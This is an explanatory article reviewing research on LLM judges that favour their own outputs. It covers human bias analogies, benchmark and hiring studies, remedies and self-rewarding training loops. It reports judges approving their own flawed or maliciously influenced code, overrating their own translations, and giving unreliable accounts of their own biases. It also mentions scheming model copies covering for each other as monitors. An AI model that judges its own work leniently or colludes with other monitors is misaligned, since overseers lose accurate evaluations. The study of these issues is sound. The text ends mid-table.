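Most studies of self-preference cannot separate the effect of a judge's identity from the effect of its standards, because a researcher can't randomly assign GPT-5's answers to a judge that has GPT-5's standards but a different identity.

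Experiments that change only the label come closer to human self-serving bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, regardless of who had made the selection. This is probably the best match so far for the human finding, although the alternative label also revealed that a machine had done the work. But when the prompt doesn't mention an author, as in most evaluation, nobody has shown that a judge favors an answer because it is the judge's own.

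### Room for interpretation

Human self-serving bias tends to grow when more than one answer is defensible. David Messick and Keith Sentis showed this in 1979 by asking people what a person should earn for 10 hours of work if someone else earned $25 for 7 hours at the same task. Equal pay would give the 10-hour worker $25, while an equal hourly rate would give about $35.71. Both rules are reasonable, and people leaned toward the one that suited them. On average, those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair for the other person, while those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker thought they should get $35.24.

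Results are mixed on whether judges favor their own outputs more when a task leaves more room for judgment. Labeling an output as the judge's own raised its scores for vague qualities more than for coherence, which a judge can check, and Claude Opus 5 showed no visible favor toward itself when it used a rubric with reference answers. But self-preference was stronger on software tests, which have definite answers, than on simple instructions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the scoring criteria gave judges more freedom but barely changed the average bias. Without labels, judges also showed no shared preference for their own story constraints, which leave about as much room for taste as any task researchers have tried.

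Guessing on hard questions can also produce errors, so ambiguity increases self-serving bias only if the extra errors favor the judge's own outputs. Researchers could test this by having the same judge score the same answers with a precise rubric and with a vague one, then comparing how much it favors its own outputs over matched answers from other sources under each rubric.

### Who the evaluator thinks wrote it

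People's judgments depend heavily on whose work they believe they are evaluating. In a study by Trouche and colleagues, participants rejected their own arguments because they thought the arguments were someone else's. If language models' self-preference worked the same way, revealing or changing the author's name should have a large effect on their judgments.

Ansari and colleagues expected the bias in medical rankings to increase when they revealed the names, but it fell slightly. Other label tests produced modest or contradictory effects, so most measured self-preference does not seem to depend on telling the judge who wrote the text.

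The timing of the bias also differs. People were less biased when they learned their roles after reading the evidence, probably because they had read it without taking a side. Panickssery and colleagues placed each name after the summary it described, yet swapping the names still reversed GPT-4's preference on XSUM. A model like GPT-4 processes each word using only the words before it, so a name that follows a summary can't change how the model processed that summary. The names must have affected the preference mainly when the model compared the summaries or gave its verdict, although the first name could also have affected how it processed the second summary, which came later.

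### Incentives and instructions

Participants in the lawsuit experiment leaned toward their own side even though they earned a bonus for a good guess. But when Babcock and Loewenstein's group asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,674, compared with $21,783 without the list, and failures to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent.

Researchers can't pay a model, but in a prompt they can promise it a reward, threaten a penalty, or ask for accuracy. No known test does this and measures self-preference. Khullar and colleagues came closest when they tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" and "objectively judge this" and saw only minor changes. But they used these phrases in the neutral condition, where the patch came from the user and the model had no bias toward its own turn to correct. Their result therefore gives little evidence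 about whether asking for fairness would help a judge that does favor itself.

Giving a model more room to reason shows what extra effort does, but not what an incentive would do. On simple instructions, it raised both Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy and its self-preference. Kunda's account would allow for this in people, since someone who wants a particular answer can use extra effort to build a better case for it. In a model, extra reasoning might repeat the judge's original mistake at greater length.

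### Unawareness

People with a self-serving bias usually think they are being fair. When Babcock and Loewenstein's group described the bias to participants before they bargained, the gap between the two sides stayed the same. Participants did get better at predicting their opponent's guess, apparently because they assumed the bias would affect the other person but not themselves.

The nearest evidence for models is indirect. *Did the Model Use That? (2026)* tests whether models can tell which outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, influenced their answers. No leading model did so accurately for every type of information. For some types, Qwen3-8B credited the information in about half of the cases where it had made no difference, so its reports on those types were close to useless.

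If models can't reliably report the influence of a passage in the prompt, they may not detect their self-preference either. But they might be better or worse at describing a preference that comes from training than the influence of a passage in the prompt. Researchers could test this directly by asking a judge how many places higher it expects to rank its own answers than outside judges do, then comparing this estimate with its measured bias.

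Inaccurate reports about its own bias would not make a language-model judge unaware in the way a human can be. The auditor in Moore and colleagues' account believes he is independent, and this belief helps to keep the bias going. A model that denies favoring its own outputs may only be giving the usual answer to such a question.

### What "self" refers to

Panickssery and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by defining their terms narrowly. They use "self" in what they call a "prosaic" sense, as opposed to an "intentional" one, which would imply that the model has some idea of itself. When they write that a model evaluates its own text, they mean that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, with a different prompt for each task.

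A person has several connections to their own work at once, while a model may have only some of them. A student who wrote an essay remembers writing it, recognizes the name on it as their own and will get the grade. A model judging its own text in a new conversation doesn't remember writing it and may not have learned its own product name. The judge and the author do share the same weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the text appears in the judge's own turn, they also share a conversation.

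Results differ depending on whether "self" means the same model, the same conversation or the same name. Judges often measurably favor outputs from their own model, but GPT-OSS 120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's faulty code than toward its own, so the outputs it favors are not simply the ones it produced. Judging an output in the same conversation that produced it had a clearer effect than labeling the output with the judge's name.

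Roytburg and colleagues object to a stronger reading. They note that researchers often describe judges' biases in human terms, and that some call this one "narcissism". Others have interpreted self-preference as a sign of situational awareness, meaning here that a model recognizes its own outputs and adjusts its verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues instead compare the judge to a student who can't solve a problem and then does badly on a multiple-choice question about it. The student may guess or rely on superficial clues, neither of which requires vanity.

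They are right that the word misleads, because it implies a cause that the measurements don't establish. It could also lead developers to the wrong remedy, such as hiding who wrote each answer from a judge that needs help with hard questions. But their objection is to the explanation, and their results still show that some large judges favor their own wrong answers more than matched ones, which a student who was guessing would not do.

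### Standing by what one has done

Khullar and colleagues instead compare models' preference for their own outputs to two other human biases. Commitment bias leads people to keep investing in a failing plan because they started it, and choice-supportive bias leads them to remember an option more favorably once they have chosen it. In both, having made or chosen something changes how a person later judges it.

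Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic case of commitment bias. Business students split a company's research money between two divisions and then learned how their choice had turned out. Those whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million in the next round. Students who learned that someone else had made the same poor choice gave the division about $9 million.

This comparison fits the results from a model's own turn better than self-serving bias does. There, too, the evaluator judges the same work more generously after producing it. In one of Khullar and colleagues' settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a code patch written under the influence of malicious instructions when the patch was presented in the model's own turn. The bias was also strongest for bad work, as in Staw's experiment, where people spent most on the choice that had failed.

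Staw's students, however, needed only to know that the decision was theirs. Models responded weakly to that information alone, both in Khullar and colleagues' test with explicit statements and in the decision test, where GPT-4o scored 0.12. Staw thought people were trying to justify themselves. Models may rate their own work highly simply because they learned from text in which people who have just proposed something usually go on to defend it. A typical continuation of the conversation would then include a high rating, without any need for self-justification. Khullar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

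The comparison also covers only some of the ways judges favor their own outputs. Khullar and colleagues distinguish their effect from self-preference, which is about which of several outputs a model chooses. A judge that sees two unlabeled answers in a new conversation has no earlier commitment to either.

### Does a self-serving bias need a motive?

Miller and Ross's argument shows that self-serving bias doesn't logically require a motive, since people could claim credit for success simply because they expected it. Gifford Bradley's 1978 definition, which Malberg and colleagues adopt, refers only to how people explain success and failure. By this definition, a model could have a self-serving bias without wanting anything. GPT-4o's answers in the manager's role would count if a comparison with other people's results confirmed the pattern.

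W. Keith Campbell and Constantine Sedikides combined the results of many experiments in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias* (1999) and found that the bias was stronger when the situation threatened people's view of themselves. Expectation alone does not obviously predict this. Most psychologists now accept that both motives and ordinary errors of reasoning contribute to the human bias.

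Language-model judges share the causes of human self-serving bias that need no motive, or something close to them. When grading, they repeat the mistakes they made in writing, apply the same standards they used to write, and assign high probability to text like their own. It is unknown whether they share any of the motivated causes, because a motive would make the bias change with the stakes, and researchers have not varied the stakes. "Self-preference" is therefore a safer name than "self-serving bias", since it describes the direction of the error without implying a cause.

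Whether a judge has a motive to favor itself matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the damage. Khullar and colleagues compare their effect with a scenario that worries safety researchers, in which copies of a scheming model (one that secretly pursues its own goals) cover for one another when monitoring each other's actions. They think the two probably have different causes, but the result is similar, because a monitor judges an action more leniently when it recognizes the action as its own. Moore and colleagues would remove the auditor's interest in keeping the client. For a model judge that has no such interest, developers have to change what it sees or use a different judge.

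## What it does to AI-assisted evaluation, and what reduces it

Self-preference changes a ranking when the extra credit exceeds the real gap between two models. Suppose model A deserves 60 points out of 100 and model B deserves 62. If A is also the judge and gives itself 4 extra points, roughly what GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench, A wins by 64 to 62. Taking every gap as A's score minus B's,

measured gap = true gap + (extra credit for A − extra credit for B)

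which here is −2 + (4 − 0) = 2.

If a judge inflates two models' scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. A developer that uses its own model to compare two of its other models may be relying on this, but judges don't always treat related models alike. On HealthBench, GPT-5 favored its own answers but scored those of a related model, GPT-OSS 120B, 1.5 points too low.

### One benchmark under two judges

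The detailed results from Pombal and colleagues show how HealthBench would have ranked their twelve models with a single judge. The table starts with the five-judge reference score, and the last two columns add one judge's deviation for each model, excluding that judge's general leniency.

| Model | Reference score | GPT-5 as the only judge | Gemma 3 4B as the only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 58.7 |
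| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.0 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.5 | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 45.6 | 58.6 |

GPT-5 already led by 8 points, so the extra credit it gave itself would only have widened its lead to 14. Gemma 3 4B would have lifted itself from tenth place among the twelve models to fifth, passing five models. The 10.9 extra points it gave itself were enough to pass four of them. It passed the fifth, Qwen3 235B, only because it also took 5.3 points off that model's score. Gemma took 12.5 points off GPT-5's score, but GPT-5 still stayed just ahead of it.

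A judge's bias toward its own outputs can more easily change a ranking when the lead is small. On K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own outputs by more than the gap between the top two models.

### Résumés rewritten by the judge's own model

Many job applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use these models to screen applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when both sides use the same model. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one of 32 to 84 words. The rest of the résumé stayed the same. The judge then saw two summaries for the same person, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

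Bias here is the probability that the judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other. A bias of 82 percentage points means that the judge picks its own summary 91 times out of 100 and the other 9 times. Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries over the human ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points.

A judge should often prefer the model's summary if it is better written, so Xu and colleagues added two controls. One is a regression on the two summaries in each pair:

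log-odds of being picked = β·(1 if the judge wrote it, otherwise 0) + measures of the text

The quality measures include length, tone, the use of pronouns and verbs, and overlap with the rest of the résumé. At equal measured quality, the bias is (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1). GPT-4o's bias was 82 percent, which corresponds to a β of about 2.3. The five largest models had biases of 67 to 82 percent, compared with 28 percent for Mistral 7B and 12 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

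These measures describe style better than quality, since two summaries can match on all of them and still differ in how clearly they present the applicant. The human summaries also varied far more in length, from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 words or fewer.

For the other control, 18 people compared summaries without knowing who wrote them. Three raters judged each comparison between two sources, with 30 pairs per rater. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still picked their own summaries over human ones that the raters considered better. This is stronger evidence than the regression, although the sample is small.

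Neither control distinguishes a judge that favors its own text from one that favors any language model's text. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues had the same three judges compare their own summaries with one another's. Before any adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over Llama's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28. But GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, by 39 points, so language models may simply prefer DeepSeek-V3's summaries.

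With the regression control, DeepSeek-V3's bias fell to 15.5 percent against Llama and 12 percent against GPT-4o. Llama showed little bias, and GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries. When the human ratings were the standard, no judge showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's, but the estimates were imprecise. For example, Llama's bias against GPT-4o was 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −22 to 47.

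Most of the preference for model-written summaries over human ones is therefore probably a preference for model-written text in general. Either way, an applicant who writes without a model is at a disadvantage. The study gives an applicant choosing between two AI assistants much weaker reason to pick the one the employer uses.

When the models only polished the human summaries, the bias against the human originals was weaker overall but still exceeded 90 percent for some models. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own edits over GPT-4o's by 23 percent and over Llama's by 8.5 percent.

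### From summaries to shortlists

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds for each. In each round, the judge shortlisted four of ten résumés. The résumés came from five people, each entered once with a summary they had written and once with a summary by the judge's model. Résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

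If the 60 percent is a ratio, it means about 2.5 places for the judge's summaries and 1.5 for the human ones. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. If it does so here too, the top figure would mean about 3.5 places for the judge's summaries and 0.5 for the human ones.

The simulation holds each person's qualifications constant, but not the quality of the writing, so some of the advantage could come from clearer summaries. Xu and colleagues write that the simulation effectively controls for résumé quality, but it controls only for the facts in the résumé. The pool also contained no summaries by other models, so the result doesn't show that using the employer's model works better than using a competitor's.

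If employers do screen this way, applicants have a reason to adopt the style the dominant model prefers. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could entrench that style, and suggest that outside auditors include self-preference in their fairness tests.

### A developer's model rates the developer's own work

A developer has a stake in how its models score, even if the judge does not. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude models carry out, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent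 in August.

The tests of self-preference don't carry over directly, because a model that assigns a level to a task isn't choosing between two answers. Claude models also don't always favor themselves, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's mixed results show. Still, a fairly small error would matter near a threshold. If the rater wrongly promotes a share r of the work that belongs below AL4, and the true share at AL4 is x, then

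reported share = x + r·(1 − x)

With r at 5 percent, a true share of 22 percent would appear as 26 percent.

A constant error of this kind could not have produced the rise since February, because it would have raised the February figure to at least 5 percent as well. Bias could explain more of the rise only if it had grown since then. That might happen if Anthropic changed raters, or if more tasks fell near the AL4 boundary, where a lenient rater is more likely to err.

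Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Asking employees instead has its own problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on an employee survey about model use. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Its earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

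An outside check would be better than either. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees'. METR has since reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review concerns the speed of progress, and Anthropic redacted much of it, so it doesn't settle whether the index's ratings are right. To test the ratings, evaluators could have people and another developer's models rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

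### Excluding related judges

The simplest remedy is never to use a model to judge its own answers or those of related models. This completely removes the judge's bias toward those answers, whatever its cause.

Including a related judge in the reference vote can hide self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-OSS 120B's self-preference ratio was 1.00, which indicates no bias, when the reference vote included its own family. The ratio rose to at least 1.26 when Pombal and colleagues removed the family's influence from the reference.

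Excluding a judge for only some candidates creates a different unfairness if judges differ in leniency. Suppose one of five judges scores everything 10 points higher than the others, which adds 2 points to the average of every model it scores. If the organizers exclude it only for its own model, that model alone doesn't get the extra 2 points. They can avoid this by first correcting each judge's scores for leniency, or by using only judges unrelated to any candidate.

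Excluding candidates from judging gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because the best judges are often candidates themselves. The loss in accuracy depends on which judges remain. GPT-5 judges code with 97 percent accuracy. A benchmark that excluded it could still use Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 95 percent, but if it had to use Qwen3 235B, accuracy would fall to 65 percent.

Organizers also have to decide which models count as related. Pombal and colleagues call this an open question, since models from different developers may share training data or have been trained on one another's outputs. A rule that only compares developers would treat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 as unrelated, even though they favored each other's image captions.

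### Panels

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias. If one of five judges gives its own model 4 extra points and the others give it none, that model's average rises by 0.8 points. In the opening example, model A would score 60.8 and model B 62, so the better model would win. But if B were better by only half a point, A would still win.

Models with no related judge on the panel remain at a disadvantage. If each of the five judges adds 4 points to its own model, those five models each gain 0.8 points in the panel's average score and keep their order, while a sixth model gains nothing. A developer with two related judges on the panel could gain up to 1.6 points. A small company or university that enters a model is unlikely to have a related judge on the panel.

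Majority voting can reduce the bias more in absolute terms than in relative terms. Suppose each of five judges wrongly passes 20 percent of failed criteria, except that one judge passes 40 percent when the output is its own. If the judges err independently, the majority wrongly passes 8.9 percent of failed criteria in that judge's outputs and 5.8 percent in other outputs. The gap between the two rates is about 3 percentage points, down from 20 for the single judge, but the ratio between them falls only from 2 to 1.5.

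Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, each from a different model family. The table lists the self-preference ratio for each judge alone, then the panel's ratio for the same model's failures.

| Model | Code, judge alone | Code, panel | Simple instructions, judge alone | Simple instructions, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
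| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the panel clearly lowered the ratio for every model except Qwen3 235B. On simple instructions, none of the individual changes is statistically significant.

GPT-5's own vote can't fully explain its remaining ratio of 4.2. A failed test needs three votes to be marked as a pass, so at least two judges from other families must have missed each failure that got through. GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot, or the judges may share some of its mistakes. Pombal and colleagues point to shared mistakes as one reason voting doesn't remove the effect. The ratios for Gemma and Llama are probably low, at 0.4 and 0.5, because stronger judges easily recognize their faulty code.

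They attribute the benefit of panels mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families. Their analysis of 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not how well the members correct one another in a vote. The averages were also higher for more accurate panels. On code, this is probably because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had the highest ratio.

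For résumés, Xu and colleagues had each large judge vote in a panel with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The bias against human-written summaries fell from 82 to 30 percent for GPT-4o, from 79 to 23 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 72 to 29 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

Replacing the two small models with coin flips would have achieved most of this reduction in bias. If a large judge picks its own summary with probability p and the other two votes are random, the panel picks that summary with probability 0.25 + 0.5·p. This halves the bias, 2p − 1, which would bring GPT-4o's from 82 percent down to 41. The small models lowered the bias more than coin flips would, perhaps because they leaned toward human summaries. But even with less bias, the panel may pick the worse summary more often than the large judge alone, because two members can outvote the most capable one.

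### Dropping criteria on which judges disagree

Another remedy, when judges use a rubric, is to remove the criteria on which they disagree. Pombal and colleagues had twelve judges assess the same simple instructions and calculated how often pairs of judges agreed on each criterion. If eleven judges mark a criterion "met" and one marks it "not met", 55 of the 66 pairs agree, or 83 percent. If the split is nine to three, 39 pairs agree, or 59 percent. A threshold of 70 percent would keep the first criterion and drop the second.

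Removing criteria with low agreement reduced self-preference on this benchmark. This makes sense if judges favor their own outputs mostly where the verdict is uncertain. The method requires several judges but no reference labels.

Dropping the criteria that judges disagree on can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, since they agree on it. It may also change what a benchmark measures. In HealthBench, for example, the criteria about communication leave more room for disagreement than those about accuracy. Without the communication criteria, the benchmark might be fairer but would measure less of how a model talks to patients. Rewriting a disputed criterion more precisely would keep its subject in the test.

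The benefit may not extend to code. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately the judges had assessed them, which is related to agreement but distinct from it. GPT-5's ratio fell from 13.7 for the hardest programs to 7.4 for easier ones, while GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 1.1 for the hardest to 7.4 for the easiest. Keeping only the clear cases would have made GPT-OSS look more biased.

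### Disguising the author

If judges favor text they recognize, rewriting that text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) by altering answers before a judge compared them. Replacing only a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed most of the stylistic differences between the answers.

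A judge that relied only on style should have become fairer with each step. The return of the bias suggests that part of it depends on content, such as the points an answer makes or a mistake the judge also makes. Content may have more influence on the verdict once the surface differences are gone. It isn't obvious how paraphrasing would help when a judge rates its own wrong answer as correct.

Rewriting can also change an answer's quality, and the rewriting model may impose a style that one of the judges favors. Code and answers that must follow exact instructions can be rewritten very little, since changing a single word or symbol can make a passing answer fail.

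### Steering the judge's internal activity

Developers who can access a model's internals can change the judge instead of the text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues did this in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper than the one with the matched control. The basic method takes three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity on examples where it wrongly favors its own answer and on examples where it judges fairly.
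2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with the bias.
3. Shift the model's activity away from that direction while it judges.

Steering, which requires no retraining, reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97 percent, far more than instructions did. But it was unreliable when the judge's preference for its own answer was deserved, or when the judge had already agreed with the reference. A judge that never chooses its own answers is also biased, so tests of a remedy should include both justified and unjustified self-preference.

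If most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty on hard questions, as the group's later work suggests, some of what steering removed may not have been favoritism. Outsiders who use GPT-5 or Claude as judges also can't use steering, because they can't change those models' internal activity.

### Telling the judge to consider only the content

An instruction is easy to add and can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues told their judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". The bias against human summaries fell from 79 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 percent for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

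They present the instruction as a way to disrupt self-recognition. The drop doesn't confirm that explanation, because the wording mentions AI in general and may have weakened a preference for any polished, model-like text. After the improvement, GPT-4o still picked its own summary about 80% of the time. A judge that mistakes its own style for better content can follow the instruction and remain just as biased.

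### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues have the judge compare outputs on individual qualities separately instead of giving a single overall verdict. They borrow the idea from research on human judgment, where breaking up a complex decision can reduce reliance on a general impression. The method changes only the prompt, and they report that it lowers self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. A reduction of that size would take a judge's bias from 0.30 to about 0.21 on their scale.

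Other results cast doubt on whether judging each quality separately works everywhere. Scoring five separate qualities did not make the judges of medical answers fairer, and the judges tested by Pombal and colleagues favored their own outputs slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. However, neither test used Yang and colleagues' method, which compares two answers on each quality.

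A team can check inexpensively whether the method helps its own judge. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But the models' labels reflect any preferences the two models share.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Reasoning first should help if a judge favors its own wrong answer because it hasn't checked that answer. The study used problems in mathematics, facts and code, where a model can work out the answer again and may find its mistake.

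The 2026 tests by Khullar and colleagues and by Pombal and colleagues were less encouraging, since neither found a reliable benefit. But the estimates from Pombal and colleagues are too imprecise to rule one out. At high effort, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio ran from 0.57 to 2.82, so the test could have missed a sizable change in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose, but even its intervals at the default setting and at high effort overlap slightly.

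A higher ratio can also accompany better judging. Suppose that without extra reasoning a judge wrongly passes 40 percent of failures, both its own and other models'. With reasoning, it passes 32 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of other models'. It makes fewer mistakes on both, yet its ratio has risen from 1.0 to 1.6. The reasoning has made this judge more useful for checking a single model's work, but has introduced a bias when it ranks its own outputs against those of other models.

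## What happens when a model's judgments train models

A judge's errors distort the ranking on a leaderboard. When a developer uses the judge to select training data, its errors also change the model that writes the next answers, and sometimes the judge itself. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference could create a feedback loop in which a model improves by its own standards without improving at the task. They trained no models and inferred this risk from single verdicts. Other researchers have run such loops, with mixed results.

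### The loop, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model supply its own training signal. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes four candidate answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average is the answer's score.
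3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. A training method called direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the model more likely to produce the winner relative to the loser.

The updated model is both writer and judge in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

Self-refinement is a similar loop that runs while the model works on a single task. The model keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the draft, and its weights don't change.

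*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaces human labels for harmful answers with a model's judgments. These judgments train a separate reward model, which stays fixed while it trains the assistant.

With rubric-based rewards, an answer's rubric score becomes its reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

### When a bonus for its own text cancels out

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the same model writes all four candidate answers and judges them. If it adds half a point to everything it wrote, all four scores rise equally, so the best and worst answers still form the same training pair that an unbiased judge would have produced. Similarly, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by the same amount throughout training, so it cannot explain a growing gap between two judges.

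Self-preference can influence training in such a loop only if the judge favors some of its own answers over others. It might favor the most typical ones, as expected under the familiarity account, or those with a mistake it repeats when grading.

Whether the bias cancels out also depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer keeps every answer that scores at least 4, a half-point bonus lets in answers that deserve 3.5. Near the top of the scale, the same bonus can give two answers of different quality the same maximum score.

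A judge that marks some failed criteria as met weakens the training signal, but training may still favor the better outputs. GPT-5 overlooked 38 percent of its own failed software tests. If it did so at random, a program that failed ten tests would appear to fail about six, and would usually still score below a program that failed none. If it mostly overlooked one kind of mistake, training would favor programs with that mistake.

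When the candidates come from several models, a uniform bonus for the judge's own answers directly changes which answers are selected. Suppose a judge compares one of its own answers with one from an equally good model, and gives its own a bonus of half a standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution, the judge chooses its own answer 64 percent of the time instead of 50. The average quality of the chosen answers drops only from 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, so a check on quality would probably miss the bias.

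### A toy model of favor for familiar answers

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A judge scores each of its own answers as

score = quality + 0.5 × familiarity

Quality and familiarity are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge keeps the best of four answers.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gains are therefore

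- quality: 1.03 / 1.118 = 0.92
- familiarity: 0.5 × 1.03 / 1.118 = 0.46

An unbiased judge would raise quality by 1.03 and would not increase familiarity. The quality gain is only about 11 percent smaller with the biased judge, but that judge also pushes the model toward its most typical answers.

The balance between gains in quality and familiarity depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.5 instead of 1, the gains would be 0.36 in quality and 0.73 in familiarity. The bias therefore matters most when the candidates are similar in quality.

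Familiarity and quality are probably related in practice. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for training in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, a measure of familiarity alone. Such training makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If one round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, they become 78, 20 and 2 percent. This helps when the most common answer is right, but otherwise it entrenches the mistake.

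The toy model also leaves out random errors by the judge, which would shrink both gains. It covers only the selection of answers, not the update that follows, which may move the model only part of the way toward them. Later rounds would differ because the candidates may become more alike and different text will be familiar to the updated model, so multiplying the gains by the number of rounds would be wrong.

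### Self-refinement raises scores without improving translations

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed models through ten rounds of self-refinement. In one task, the models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages into English. They marked errors in their own drafts, subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, to a minimum of −25. A revision replaced the draft only if the model gave it a higher score.

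Bias here is the model's score minus the true score. A graduate student graded samples of 50 translations from Yoruba, a West African language, before and after the ten rounds. Measured against these grades, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human grades for quality did not measurably improve, although the translations scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding.

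One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human grader scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the meaning was still wrong and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 no longer found any errors.

The gap would grow even if the judge made random errors and had no self-preference, because the rule accepts a revision only when its score rises and so tends to select revisions that the judge overrates. The growth is real, but it doesn't show that the models increasingly favored their own work.

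The same problem affects an experiment on the selection step of self-rewarding training, in which Llama 2 7B chose the best of its own translations. Its bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. If a judge's score is quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 32 candidates would appear to be 2.9 standard deviations of quality above average but would actually be only 1.5 above.

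A test with outside translations comes closer to isolating self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too low, but all three models' bias rose after the paraphrasing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues think this happened mainly because the paraphrasing lowered the translations' quality and the models mistook the change for an improvement. The models may have favored their own style, but a smoother paraphrase could have misled other judges too.

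With outside feedback, all three models' translations improved over five rounds, and their bias was lower than with self-feedback. The feedback came from InstructScore, a program that compared each draft with a human translation and marked where each error was and how serious it was, without correcting it. This test favors outside feedback because InstructScore had access to a correct translation, which a judge that was merely unrelated to the model would not have.

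Self-feedback can still improve a model's output. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text using about 30 given concepts, the share of its texts that covered all of them rose from about 2 percent to 20 percent by around the fifth round. Its own estimates of coverage rose much faster.

### Self-rewarding training can improve a model

Yuan and colleagues' model did better by several outside measures after training on its own grades:

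| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | GSM8K, math | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
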